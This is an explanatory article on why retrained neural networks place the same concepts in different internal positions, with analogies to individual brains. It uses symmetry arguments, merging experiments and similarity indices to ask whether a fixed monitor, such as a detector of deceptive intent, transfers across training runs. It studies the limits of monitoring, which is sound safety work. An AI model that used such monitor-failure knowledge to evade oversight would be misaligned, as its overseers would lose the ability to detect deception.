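# Seed-dependent internal features in neural networks and individual variability in brains

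## Random seeds, individual brains and the problem of a fixed readout

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them using examples. Training one design twice on the same data, from different random starts, usually produces two networks with nearly the same test scores but different internal workings. Their neurons match only in part, and so do the patterns of activity that represent particular concepts. Something similar is true of people. Two adults can share the concept of a dog, and agree about nearly every dog they meet, while the cells that carry the concept differ between their brains.

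Because a network's internal features can vary with its random seed, it is hard to find a concept inside a network without first studying that network. A safety team, for example, might want a detector of deceptive intent built for this year's model to work equally well on next year's. Some researchers think a similar problem arose in evolution, since the genome specifies instincts before the brain has learned the concepts they respond to. The difficulty depends on what stays the same across training runs, which experiments can measure.

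### From a seed to a trained network

Neurons in an artificial network are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. For each batch of training examples, a formula called the loss measures the network's errors, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

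If all the neurons in a layer began with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same corrections and remain identical. Random initial weights prevent this, and small early differences determine which function each neuron develops.

A *random seed* is the number that sets these random choices, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of "random" values. Studies differ in what else the seed controls. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, changed only the initial weights of their image classifiers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, also changed the data order. They took Pythia, a family of small open language models, and added nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Their software shuffles documents before cutting them into training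 sequences, so changing the seed changes where the text is cut as well as its order.

*Retrained networks* have the same architecture and are trained from scratch on the same data with different seeds, so each develops its own internal layout. A *fine-tuned copy* starts from the trained weights of an existing network and trains further, so it begins with that network's internal layout.

### Activations, directions and readouts

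For each input, a layer of *n* neurons produces a list of *n* numbers, its *activation*, which we can picture as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Occasionally a single neuron tracks a recognisable concept. More often, a concept corresponds to a *direction* in that space, and the activation moves along it as the concept becomes more strongly present. A direction usually combines small contributions from many neurons.

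A *readout* is any function that takes an activation and returns a score for a concept. The simplest is linear and computes **w** · **h** + *b* for an activation **h**. It multiplies each neuron's value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The weights **w** specify which neurons count and by how much.

A *probe* is a small readout, usually linear, that a researcher fits to a trained network. The researcher collects the network's activations for labelled inputs, such as sentences with positive and negative sentiment, and uses an algorithm to find the weights **w** that best separate the activations by label. A *monitor* is a readout that flags unwanted behaviour while a network is in use. A *fixed readout* has weights chosen before the network it reads is trained. A probe becomes a fixed readout when a researcher applies it, unchanged, to a network trained later.

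### Shared concepts, different cells

The best measurements in humans come from functional MRI, which tracks activity in small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. According to *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020), the information that people share is in fine-grained patterns whose layout differs from person to person. In one of their tests, people watch the same film in the scanner, and a classifier uses other viewers' responses to identify which short segment a given viewer was watching. When the researchers match brains by anatomy, treating the same location in each cortex as equivalent, the classifier is right 1.0% of the time on average. When they first fit a transformation that maps each person's response patterns into a common space, it is right 13.7% of the time. Chance is below 0.1%, so matching by anatomy recovers some of the shared information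 in the recordings, but it misses much of what the transformation recovers.

Brains are much more alike at a coarse scale than at the level of individual cells. The Transmitter's *Reverse engineering neural circuits success stories from computational neuroscience* notes that the layout of specialised clusters in the cortex is quite consistent across individuals, which suggests some innate scaffolding. An innate circuit could perhaps rely on a cluster being in roughly the same place in different brains, but it could not rely on particular cells having the same role.

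Smell offers an example at the level of cells. In the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for odour, each odour excites a sparse and apparently random scatter of neurons, and *Development and Organization of the Evolutionarily Conserved Three-Layered Olfactory Cortex* infers that experience builds the representation. Chen and Wilson (2026), in *Spatial segregation of piriform output neurons toward cognitive and emotional networks*, also describe odour input there as random, but they find that the neurons sending signals to two different brain regions occupy largely separate zones. A neighbouring area, the cortical amygdala, keeps some of the orderly map it receives from the olfactory bulb. *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* links this order to the area's role in innate reactions to odours. Innate reactions seem to rely on areas where the location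 of the response to an odour is predictable. This evidence is only suggestive, because none of these studies compares individual cells' responses to the same odour across individuals.

### The innate-readout problem

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, describes how this problem arises in brains. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* he proposes that over 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, starts life without useful content and learns everything it comes to represent. The rest is the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he calls the Steering Subsystem and which contain the hardwired circuits behind innate drives. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) considers a man whose acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics implying that he is stupid. He feels stung, which Byrnes attributes to a hardwired circuit for wanting to be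 liked. But Rita, politics and implied insults are concepts he learned during his life, and they exist in his cortex as unlabelled firing patterns. The genome cannot wire the circuit to those neurons, because it does not specify which neurons they will be. An explanation that relies on learning to find the connection must also identify the signal that marks the connection as correct. Byrnes grants that one could avoid the problem by denying that the cortex learns from scratch, but his own answer is that the brain trains readouts during life, using innate reactions as the training signal.

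*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) compares the genome to engineers training a neural network. Suppose the engineers want an AI that values trees, and plan to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. The trained network may well contain a good concept of a tree, but the engineers can't write the code to read it before training, because they don't know which circuits will encode it or how. Turner argues that the genome likewise can't specify in advance how to read a concept such as death from the brain. He makes an exception for sensory inputs. The nerve cells leaving the retina are in predictable places, so evolution could hardwire a crude detector of cute faces to them.

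One reply is that development may put a learned concept in roughly the same relative position in everybody. Turner answers that people blind from birth care about others even though their cortex develops markedly different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual location for the concept of a person would check the wrong one. This is evidence against location-checking as the main cause of such caring, but such a circuit could still help in most people and have backups. Turner put the chance that genetically specified circuits detect several interesting mental events at 8%, then at 3%, though these are personal estimates. Another reader objected that evolution may never have needed to locate concepts, because it could tie goals to signals of bodily state that older circuits already handled. That would avoid the problem by using signals with known locations, but it would not show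 that a hardwired circuit can find a concept whose location is unknown.

A reward function, the program that scores an artificial network during training, must exist at the first training step. To reward something about the network's concepts, it needs a readout, and the readout needs a direction **w**. But at that step the weights are random and no direction represents "tree". One will come to represent it during training, and the seed helps determine which. A monitor written before training has the same problem. In the worst case, each seed places the concept independently of every other seed. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 (one over the square root of 1,000), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so a readout fixed on one network would pick up almost nothing of the concept in another. How far real networks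 are from this worst case is an empirical question.

A fixed readout can also succeed if the quantity it needs does not depend on location. *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, a modelling study of smell circuits, found that the output neurons of randomly wired circuits can respond alike across individuals without any learning. An earlier model by Schaffer and colleagues had produced the opposite result, and the study attributes the disagreement mainly to a step in that model that shifted each output neuron's incoming weights to an average of zero. This step probably matters because a readout with mostly positive weights partly measures total activity, which is the same whichever cells contribute to it. But total activity is a coarse signal, and it is hard to see how a sum over all neurons could separate an honest answer from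 a deceptive one.

### Behaviour, information and location

Asking whether retrained networks "learn the same thing" can mean at least three things: whether they behave alike, whether they hold the same information, and whether they hold it in the same place. The answers can differ for the same pair of networks. Suppose two networks are identical except that the neuron for trees is number 12 in one and number 700 in the other, with all its connections moved along with it. Their outputs agree on every input, and a newly fitted probe finds trees equally well in both, but a readout fixed on neuron 12 works only in the first.

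Evidence from small language models is mixed on whether the seed affects behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was consistent across seeds, except in two of their fifty runs, both of which had sudden spikes in the loss. Agreement on individual answers was weaker, so two seeds can have the same accuracy but get different questions wrong. By the end of training, this agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

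Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models assign to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*)/*p*′(*s*)], where *p* and *p*′ are the two networks' probabilities for token *s*. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Until about training step 256, the models' predictions rapidly become more alike as they all learn how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when the models start to use context, their predictions move apart even though they all keep improving. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they started. By the end of training, the models agree closely on function words such as pronouns and determiners, but less on nouns, verbs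 and adjectives. On rare tokens, they finish further apart than they started. Most concepts that a monitor would look for belong with the nouns and verbs, so average agreement may overstate how well the models agree on them.

In a loose sense, networks hold the same information if a probe can extract the concept from each. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes for seven labelling tasks, from parts of speech to sentiment and topic, and report that representations stay similar across seeds by this standard. They penalised complicated probes because an unpenalised probe can learn to map even random activations to the right labels. But they fitted a new probe to every network. They measured position only by the angle between the subspaces that two probes use, and they did this only for successive checkpoints of a single run, not across seeds.

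A stricter reading, which Haxby and colleagues use to define information, requires the same *representational geometry*, the pattern of distances between a layer's responses to a set of inputs. Mehrer and colleagues compared this geometry across ten image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and scored between 84.4% and 85.9%. They computed the distance between the responses to every pair of 1,000 pictures from ten categories, then measured how much of the variation in those distances two networks shared. In the last layer they examined, the shared variation was 44%, and it rose to 88% when they replaced the pictures in each category with their average. The position of the cat category relative to the dog category is thus fairly similar across networks, but the positions of particular cats relative to one another are much less so.

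Neither figure measures location. Distances between points stay the same if one shuffles the neurons or rotates the whole space, and Mehrer and colleagues chose their measure partly for that reason. Even a score of 100% would not show whether a readout fixed on one network works on the next. That depends on location, and the direct test is to apply the old **w** to the new network without refitting anything. For the test to succeed, both networks must contain the information being read out, but they need not behave identically, and identical behaviour would not guarantee success.

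### The network's seed and the dictionary's seed

Searching for concepts without labels adds another source of randomness. Researchers usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, smaller model trained on the activations of a finished network. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries in a large dictionary. A common form computes **f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then the reconstruction **ĥ** = *W*_d**f** + **b**_d. Training reduces the squared error between **h** and **ĥ** plus a penalty that keeps most entries of **f** at zero. Each entry of **f** is a *dictionary feature*, with an encoder vector (a row of *W*ₑ) that detects it and a decoder vector (a column of *W*_d) that adds it to the reconstruction.

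The SAE also starts from random weights, so two dictionaries trained on the same network with different seeds can differ. A mismatch between dictionaries from two retrained networks may therefore come from the networks, the dictionaries or both. Giving both SAEs the same seed does not remove the ambiguity, because they then start from the same dictionary but train on activations in different coordinate systems. The useful control is to train two SAEs with different seeds on a single network, which shows how much disagreement the method produces by itself.

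For someone running a monitor, the dictionary's seed matters less than the network's. They can save the dictionary and keep using it as long as the network stays the same, but training the network from a new seed changes the activations the dictionary was built for.

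## Why two networks can compute the same function with different internal coordinates

The training data does not determine which neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) should respond to trees. Most architectures do not determine this either, because their hidden neurons are interchangeable. In some parts of a network, even the coordinate axes are arbitrary.

### Reordering the hidden neurons

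Take a network with one hidden layer of *m* neurons, f(**x**) = *W*₂ η(*W*₁**x**). Row *i* of *W*₁ holds the incoming weights of neuron *i*, and column *i* of *W*₂ holds its outgoing weights. The function η, for example ReLU, acts on each neuron's total separately. A permutation matrix *P* has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a vector by *P* reorders its entries. Now replace *W*₁ with *PW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ. The new network computes

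*W*₂*P*ᵀ η(*PW*₁**x**) = *W*₂*P*ᵀ*P* η(*W*₁**x**) = *W*₂ η(*W*₁**x**).

The first step works because η acts on every entry in the same way, so reordering the entries before or after applying it gives the same result. The second works because *P*ᵀ undoes *P*. Reordering the hidden neurons, even if every one of them moves, therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input, a property called *permutation symmetry*.

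Three hidden neurons can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, and ten in 3,628,800. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates that a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements, compared with an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

The seed determines which of these arrangements a run produces, because neither the initialization nor the training algorithm depends on a neuron's position. The usual initialization draws every neuron's weights from the same distribution, so all orderings of a given set of starting neurons are equally likely. If two runs start with the same neurons in different orders and train on the same batches, gradient descent makes the same updates to corresponding neurons at every step, and the runs finish with the same neurons, still in different orders. If exactly one of 512 neurons comes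 to respond to trees, there is therefore a 1 in 512 chance that it is neuron 12, where a fixed readout might be placed.

A direction that spreads over many neurons can survive reordering slightly better. If one randomly reorders the entries of a readout **w**, the expected cosine between the old and new versions is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. This equals 1 when all the weights are the same and 0 when they average to zero. Only the part of the readout that measures total activity survives, as in the randomly wired smell circuits.

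### When whole rotations are free

Without η, the next layer could correct for any rotation of the hidden space, because *W*₂*W*₁**x** = (*W*₂*Q*ᵀ)(*QW*₁**x**) for any rotation matrix *Q*. An elementwise nonlinearity generally prevents this. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the next layer can't generally undo a rotation of a ReLU layer's inputs, though it can undo a reordering of the units.

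Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain a large space without this restriction. For each token, the layers share a running vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream through weight matrices and adds its result back through another weight matrix. One can rotate the stream by *Q* if one also rotates the token embeddings and multiplies every writing matrix by *Q* and every reading matrix by *Q*ᵀ on the other side. The neurons inside the layers then receive the same inputs as before.

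Normalization complicates this a little. In a common version, a layer first divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain, and this step does depend on the axes. But the gains are only a linear rescaling, so one can fold them into the reading matrix that follows, after which every rotation leaves the function unchanged. (Some transformers also subtract the average across coordinates. One can fold that step into the neighbouring matrices too.)

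Training can favor some angles over others, even if a network could sit at any of them. All angles are equally likely under plain gradient descent with normally distributed starting weights and no gains, because rotating the starting weights rotates the entire training run. But language models usually train with optimizers such as Adam, which adjusts each weight's step size using only that weight's recent gradients. Gains and coordinate-by-coordinate optimizers both treat the axes differently from other directions, so features may line up with the axes more often than they would under a random rotation.

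### A readout after a random rotation

Suppose two networks are identical except for a random rotation *Q* of a 512-dimensional space. Let **w** be a fixed readout of length 1 that points along the concept's direction in the first network. In the second network, the concept lies along *Q***w**, which is equally likely to point in any direction. The cosine between the two directions is *c* = **w** · *Q***w**. Its expected value is 0 because *Q***w** is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. If the first axis is chosen to lie along **w**, then *c* is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's 512 coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/512. The standard deviation of *c* is therefore 1/√512, or about 0.044.

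Suppose a monitor looks for a concept that is present in half the inputs and shifts the activation by three standard deviations of the background variation. Suppose also that this variation is normal and equally large in every direction. With its threshold halfway along the shift, the monitor's readout is right 93% of the time on the first network. On the second, a cosine of 0.044 leaves a shift of only 0.13 standard deviations along **w**, so the readout is right about 53% of the time, even with the threshold reset to the new midpoint. A cosine of −0.044 is just as likely and gives 47%, so the average accuracy over seeds is 50%, the same as chance.

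Adam's preference for the axes does not obviously help a fixed readout, which needs something to distinguish one axis from another. Adam treats all the axes alike, and both ends of each axis alike, so in a stream without the averaging step the seed can still shuffle the coordinates and flip their signs. If the shuffle and flips are random, the cosine between any direction and its transformed version again has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1/√512. The distance between the spaces of real language models has to be measured, as in the attempts to move probes between them.

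### Merging two networks as a test

Because of these symmetries, two runs can differ in layout alone, but they might also have learned different features. One way to find out is to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's and then average the two sets of weights. If the same features now occupy the same positions, the averaged network should still work. Without the reordering, averaging would blend a tree neuron with whichever unrelated neuron had the same number.

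The test measures the loss *L* along the straight line from one set of weights, Θ_A, to the other, Θ_B. The *loss barrier* is the largest value of *L*((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) for λ between 0 and 1, minus the average loss of the two endpoints. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have *linear mode connectivity*. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most pairs of networks trained by ordinary gradient methods would have it after a suitable reordering of their units.

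Ainsworth and colleagues developed *weight matching*, a fast way to search for that reordering, which tries to bring network B's weights as close as possible to network A's by rearranging its neurons. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable because each layer's order affects the next. But finding the best order for one layer while the others stay fixed is a standard assignment problem with an efficient solution, so the algorithm reorders one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes. In a handful of trials where they had scrambled a network themselves, the algorithm recovered the exact scrambling in three or four passes. They also tried *activation matching*, which pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs.

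On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reordering removed the barrier between independently trained networks. It did the same for a very wide version of the ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it reduced the barrier by 67%.

The successes depended on favourable conditions. *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the zero-barrier results used a particular kind of normalization and networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual, although Jordan and colleagues later relaxed the normalization condition. Ainsworth and colleagues list failures, including networks early in training, some learning rates that were too high or too low, and the ConvNeXt architecture, which has few permutation symmetries. These failures do not refute the conjecture, because nobody can search all the arrangements and the algorithm may have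 missed a good one. But Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that reordering does not fully explain how separate runs are related, and that more general linear relationships connect their activations.

Ainsworth and colleagues also built a counterexample by hand, consisting of two tiny networks that both classify points perfectly by checking whether *x*₁ is negative and *x*₂ is positive. One checks *x*₂ in its first layer and *x*₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. No reordering of units within layers connects them. Because these networks were not trained, they do not contradict a conjecture about trained networks. Still, they show that a fixed readout can fail because the concept may be in a different layer, which no permutation or rotation within a layer can repair.

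### What a low barrier shows about features

Even a zero barrier does not show that the neurons match. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that in nearly every layer, the merged network's activation pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two original networks' activations. This is good evidence that merging combines features layer by layer and doesn't just happen to produce the right outputs. But the two original activations were not closely aligned with each other, even after the reordering. A readout that works on one network would therefore lose some accuracy on its reordered partner, and the barrier does not measure that loss.

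Ito and colleagues (2026) found that sufficiently wide networks tend to merge well without any reordering. According to the summary of their explanation in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026), each network leaves much of a wide layer's space unused, and the unused parts are arranged so that the merged network behaves increasingly like the two originals working side by side. If so, good merging would not require matching neurons. The clearest successes of weight matching come from very wide networks, so they may be weaker evidence of shared features than they first appeared.

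Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish two claims about reordering. The weak claim is that every pair of networks has some reordering that connects it, but different pairs may need different reorderings. The strong claim is that each network has a single standard order that connects it to all the others at once. They argue that existing experiments support only the weak claim, though they found that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases.

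Errors can accumulate when reorderings are fitted between pairs of networks and then chained, which would matter to anyone who wanted to reuse a monitor across successive models. *$C^2M^3$* (Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, 2024) used weight matching to chain reorderings from network A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If the reorderings were consistent, A's weights would return to their original arrangement. They ended up at a distance of 41.07 from the originals, with a loss barrier in between. The paper's own method, which fits all the reorderings together, brings the distance to zero. With pairwise matching, it would be safer to match each new model directly to the one on which the monitor was built.

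Timing is a bigger obstacle for a reward function, because matching requires a network that has already been trained. Sharma and colleagues found that a reordering fitted to two finished networks also aligns their earlier checkpoints at each step, so the correspondence is in some sense present during training. But reorderings they computed from the starting weights did not reduce the barriers between the finished networks. Being able to identify the correspondence after training therefore does not mean we can calculate it at the first step, when a reward function would need it.

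Copies of a partly trained network are much easier to connect. If the copies continue training on differently ordered data, they often remain connected without any reordering of their units. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which this became possible after about 3% of training for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a larger one on ImageNet. Before that point, even copies with identical starting weights ended up with barriers between them, so data order also affects the layout in these networks. Fine-tuning starts long after this stage, so there is reason to expect fine-tuned copies to keep their layouts, although Ainsworth and colleagues mention a study in which fine-tuning did not always preserve the connection.

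### Giving neurons an identity

Instead of undoing the seed's choice after training, one could design the network so that the seed has less to choose. Bürgin and colleagues study when this works. They call neurons *identifiable* if training assigns the same features to the same neurons across independent runs. They examine layers in which the trainable weights *W* are only part of the weights that the layer uses:

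*W*_eff = *F* + *D* ⊙ *W*.

Here *F* is a table of fixed offsets, *D* is a table of fixed multipliers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. All runs share *F* and *D*, but each starts *W* from a new seed. A zero in *D* freezes the corresponding connection at its value in *F*. Lim and colleagues had proposed a design of this kind in 2024 and proved that it removes permutation symmetry if every neuron has a different pattern of frozen connections, because swapping two neurons would then change the architecture.

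Bürgin and colleagues show that a network whose architecture is asymmetric in this way can still be symmetric in practice, because its inputs rarely fill the whole input space. If a neuron lacks a connection to one pixel, it can usually recover much the same information from neighbouring pixels that vary with that pixel. Bürgin and colleagues therefore consider each neuron's *effective function class*, the set of functions it can compute on the inputs the layer actually receives.

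Suppose those inputs lie in a *k*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space, and let the columns of *U* be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The function neuron *i* computes on these inputs then depends only on the *k* numbers **a** = *U*ᵀ(**f**ᵢ + **d**ᵢ ⊙ **w**ᵢ), where **f**ᵢ, **d**ᵢ and **w**ᵢ are the neuron's rows of *F*, *D* and *W*. Equivalently, **a** = **v**ᵢ + *M*ᵢ**w**ᵢ, where **v**ᵢ = *U*ᵀ**f**ᵢ is the fixed part and *M*ᵢ = *U*ᵀdiag(**d**ᵢ) determines how the trainable weights can change **a**. If *M*ᵢ has rank *k* for every neuron, each neuron can reach every possible **a**, so all the neurons have the same effective function class even if their frozen connections differ.

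Even so, one neuron may need larger weights than another to compute the same function. Bürgin and colleagues define the *realization cost* of a function for a neuron as the smallest length of **w**ᵢ that produces it. When *M*ᵢ has full rank, the squared cost is (**a** − **v**ᵢ)ᵀ*S*ᵢ⁻¹(**a** − **v**ᵢ), with *S*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ*M*ᵢᵀ. Training tends to favour small weights, either through an explicit penalty called weight decay or through gradient descent itself, so if swapping two neurons' features would make the weights much larger, training should usually settle on the same assignment of features to neurons.

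In the paper's example, four inputs vary along only two directions, (1, ε, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, ε). The first neuron can train only its connections to inputs 1 and 4, and the second only its connections to inputs 2 and 3. The other connections are frozen. The first neuron receives the first direction at full strength through input 1, but the second direction only at strength ε through input 4. With ε = 0.1, it needs a weight ten times as large to respond equally to the second direction. The reverse is true for the second neuron, so each neuron is better suited to a different direction. With ε = 1, both neurons need equally large weights for either direction, and the frozen connections no longer favor a different direction for each neuron.

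Real data usually resemble the second case, because their variation is spread over many inputs. Bürgin and colleagues measure this with *coherence*, which is high when a few inputs carry most of the variation in some direction. They prove that when the multipliers are chosen at random and coherence is low, *S*ᵢ is nearly the same for every neuron and penalizes every direction nearly equally. Removing connections at random is therefore unlikely to give neurons stable identities.

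Large fixed offsets are more effective. When they dominate the trained weights, swapping neurons *i* and *j* raises the squared cost by roughly 2‖**v**ᵢ − **v**ⱼ‖²/μ, where μ is the average squared multiplier. The assignment is stable if no two neurons have similar fixed parts *on the data*. With random offsets and *m* neurons, the smallest gap between fixed parts shrinks roughly as *m*^(−2/*k*), where *k* is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. For 64 neurons, this factor is 1/64 in two dimensions but about 0.77 in 32. In two dimensions, some fixed parts are so close together that swapping their neurons barely raises the squared cost.

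### How well the designs worked

Bürgin and colleagues trained ordinary and modified networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and merged eight pairs of each kind, with and without reordering. Frozen connections with zero offsets made little difference. On MNIST, networks with these connections had a high barrier without reordering, as ordinary networks did, and reordering helped both about equally. Networks with large offsets had low barriers without reordering on MNIST and, to some degree, on CIFAR-10. An alternative design that adds fixed random noise to all the weights still benefited from reordering on CIFAR-10, so the positions of its neurons were not fully fixed there.

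Merging is an indirect test, for the reasons above, but they also compared activations. For each pair of runs, they added up the correlations between neurons with the same number, then compared this total with the totals for the best reordering they could find and for a random order. As the offsets grew, the total for the original numbering came close to the best total, while the totals for random orders stayed well below it. This comparison is closer than merging to testing what a fixed readout needs. It shows that, at large offsets, reordering would barely increase the total correlation, though neurons with the same number may still correlate imperfectly.

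Two experiments with artificial data support the theory's explanation of why the designs work. In the first, networks with large offsets and 64 neurons per layer were trained on data of different dimensions. When the weights of two runs were averaged, training accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points for two-dimensional data, 15.7 points for eight-dimensional data and 6.1 points for 32-dimensional data. Each figure is an average over only two pairs of networks, but the trend matches the theory's prediction. The second experiment used zero offsets and copied each of two underlying variables into one to ten inputs. The networks merged well when each variable occupied a single input and badly when it was spread over many. Frozen connections can therefore be enough on their own when coherence is high.

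Network designers can therefore partly choose where features are located. A layer can put the same features in the same neurons across seeds if every run shares the same fixed offsets, the offsets are large compared with the learned weights, and the inputs vary in enough dimensions for the number of neurons. But the network becomes less flexible as the offsets dominate, because it gets closer to a fixed set of random features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network cannot approximate certain functions well when the offsets dominate. Their experiments do not show how much flexibility a large language model would lose.

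Repeatable positions would be more useful for a monitor than for a reward function. The offsets make a tree neuron likely to appear in the same position in each run, but a developer must first train one network to find out which position that is. The developer could then set up a readout on that network and reuse it on later runs of the same design. A reward function for the first run would need something stronger, such as a training method that assigns the concept to a position chosen beforehand.

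## What CKA and other similarity indices count as the same

Reordering or rotating a layer can leave a network's function unchanged, so researchers compare the structure of two networks using scores that these changes don't affect. A *similarity index* takes the activations of two layers on the same inputs and returns one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), the index that most later work on artificial networks uses. CKA ignores where features are located, although a fixed readout depends on their location.

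### How linear CKA works

Run *n* inputs through two networks and record one layer of each. Let *X* hold the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let *Y* hold the second network's activations with the inputs in the same order. The layers can have different numbers of neurons. Next, subtract each column's average, so that a neuron's baseline activity doesn't count. Linear CKA is then

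CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Each entry of *Y*ᵀ*X* multiplies the values of two neurons, one from each network, on every input and adds up the products. It is far from zero when the two neurons rise and fall together, or when one rises as the other falls. The numerator sums the squares of these entries over every pair of neurons, so the neurons don't have to be matched first. The denominator applies the same calculation within each network, which cancels differences in overall scale and keeps the score between 0 and 1.

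The numerator can also be computed from pairs of inputs. The matrix *XX*ᵀ is a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, which is large when the network responds to both in a similar way. Multiplying matching entries of *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ and adding up the products gives exactly ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖², so CKA is the cosine between two tables of similarities. If one rotates the activations by *Q*, the table becomes *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, and the score stays the same. Stretching a single direction does change the table. (Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this usually made little difference.)

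### A perfect score and a failed readout

Suppose four inputs carry two concepts, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (−1). Network 1 has one neuron for A and one for B, so the rows of *X* are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Network 2 has the same two neurons in the opposite order, which swaps the columns.

Every column already averages zero, so no centering is needed. *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* both have 4s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a Frobenius norm of √32. *Y*ᵀ*X* has 4s off the diagonal and zeros on it, so its squared norm is 32. CKA is therefore 32/(√32 × √32) = 1.

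The readout (1, 0) returns the value of the first neuron. In network 1 it gives 1, 1, −1, −1, which is A. In network 2 it gives 1, −1, 1, −1, which is B. It therefore matches A on only the first and last inputs, which is chance accuracy. A probe fitted to network 2 to predict A would learn (0, 1) and make no mistakes. The original readout would also make no mistakes if someone first swapped network 2's columns back.

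### Comparing distances, subspaces and neurons

Neuroscientists more often use *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which measures the distances between responses within each system and correlates them across the two systems. When Mehrer and colleagues used RSA to compare image classifiers, the result depended strongly on the choice of distance. The shared variation in the networks' last layer was 44% with correlation distance and 74% with Euclidean distance. Unlike Euclidean distance, correlation distance can change somewhat under rotation, because it first subtracts each response's average across neurons.

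*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the index is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Because any weighted sum is allowed, applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the index. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its responses to them are linearly independent, any index with this invariance gives the layer the same score regardless of what it has learned. Two variants are meant to make CCA less sensitive to noise. SVCCA first discards the directions in which activations vary least, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity. Linear regression, which predicts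 one network's neurons from the other's, has this invariance only for the predicting layer.

*Procrustes distance* treats each layer's activations as a cloud of points. After centering both clouds and scaling them to the same size, it rotates or reflects one to fit the other and measures the remaining mismatch, min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ over all orthogonal matrices *Q*. If the layers differ in width, researchers can pad the narrower one with zeros, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does. Because the best *Q* aligns the two layers, one could also use it to transfer a readout from one network to the other.

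For each input, *nearest-neighbour overlap* finds the *k* inputs with the closest responses in each network, then averages the fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share. It depends on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two networks can rank all distances in the same order, and so agree on every neighbour, but still fail a CKA criterion because one stretches large distances more than the other. *RL's Razor* (2025) defines a hybrid index, CKNNA, that applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks.

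Matching methods compare individual neurons. One-to-one matching reorders one network's neurons to fit the other's as closely as possible, but it requires layers of equal size. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removes this restriction by dividing each neuron's weight among several partners, where all neurons in a layer have the same total weight. A simpler method, which pairs each neuron with its best partner, can be misleading. In the paper's example, networks X and Y have nothing in common, but a larger network Z contains copies of the neurons in both. The simpler method matches both X and Y to Z perfectly, while soft matching scores each match at 50%.

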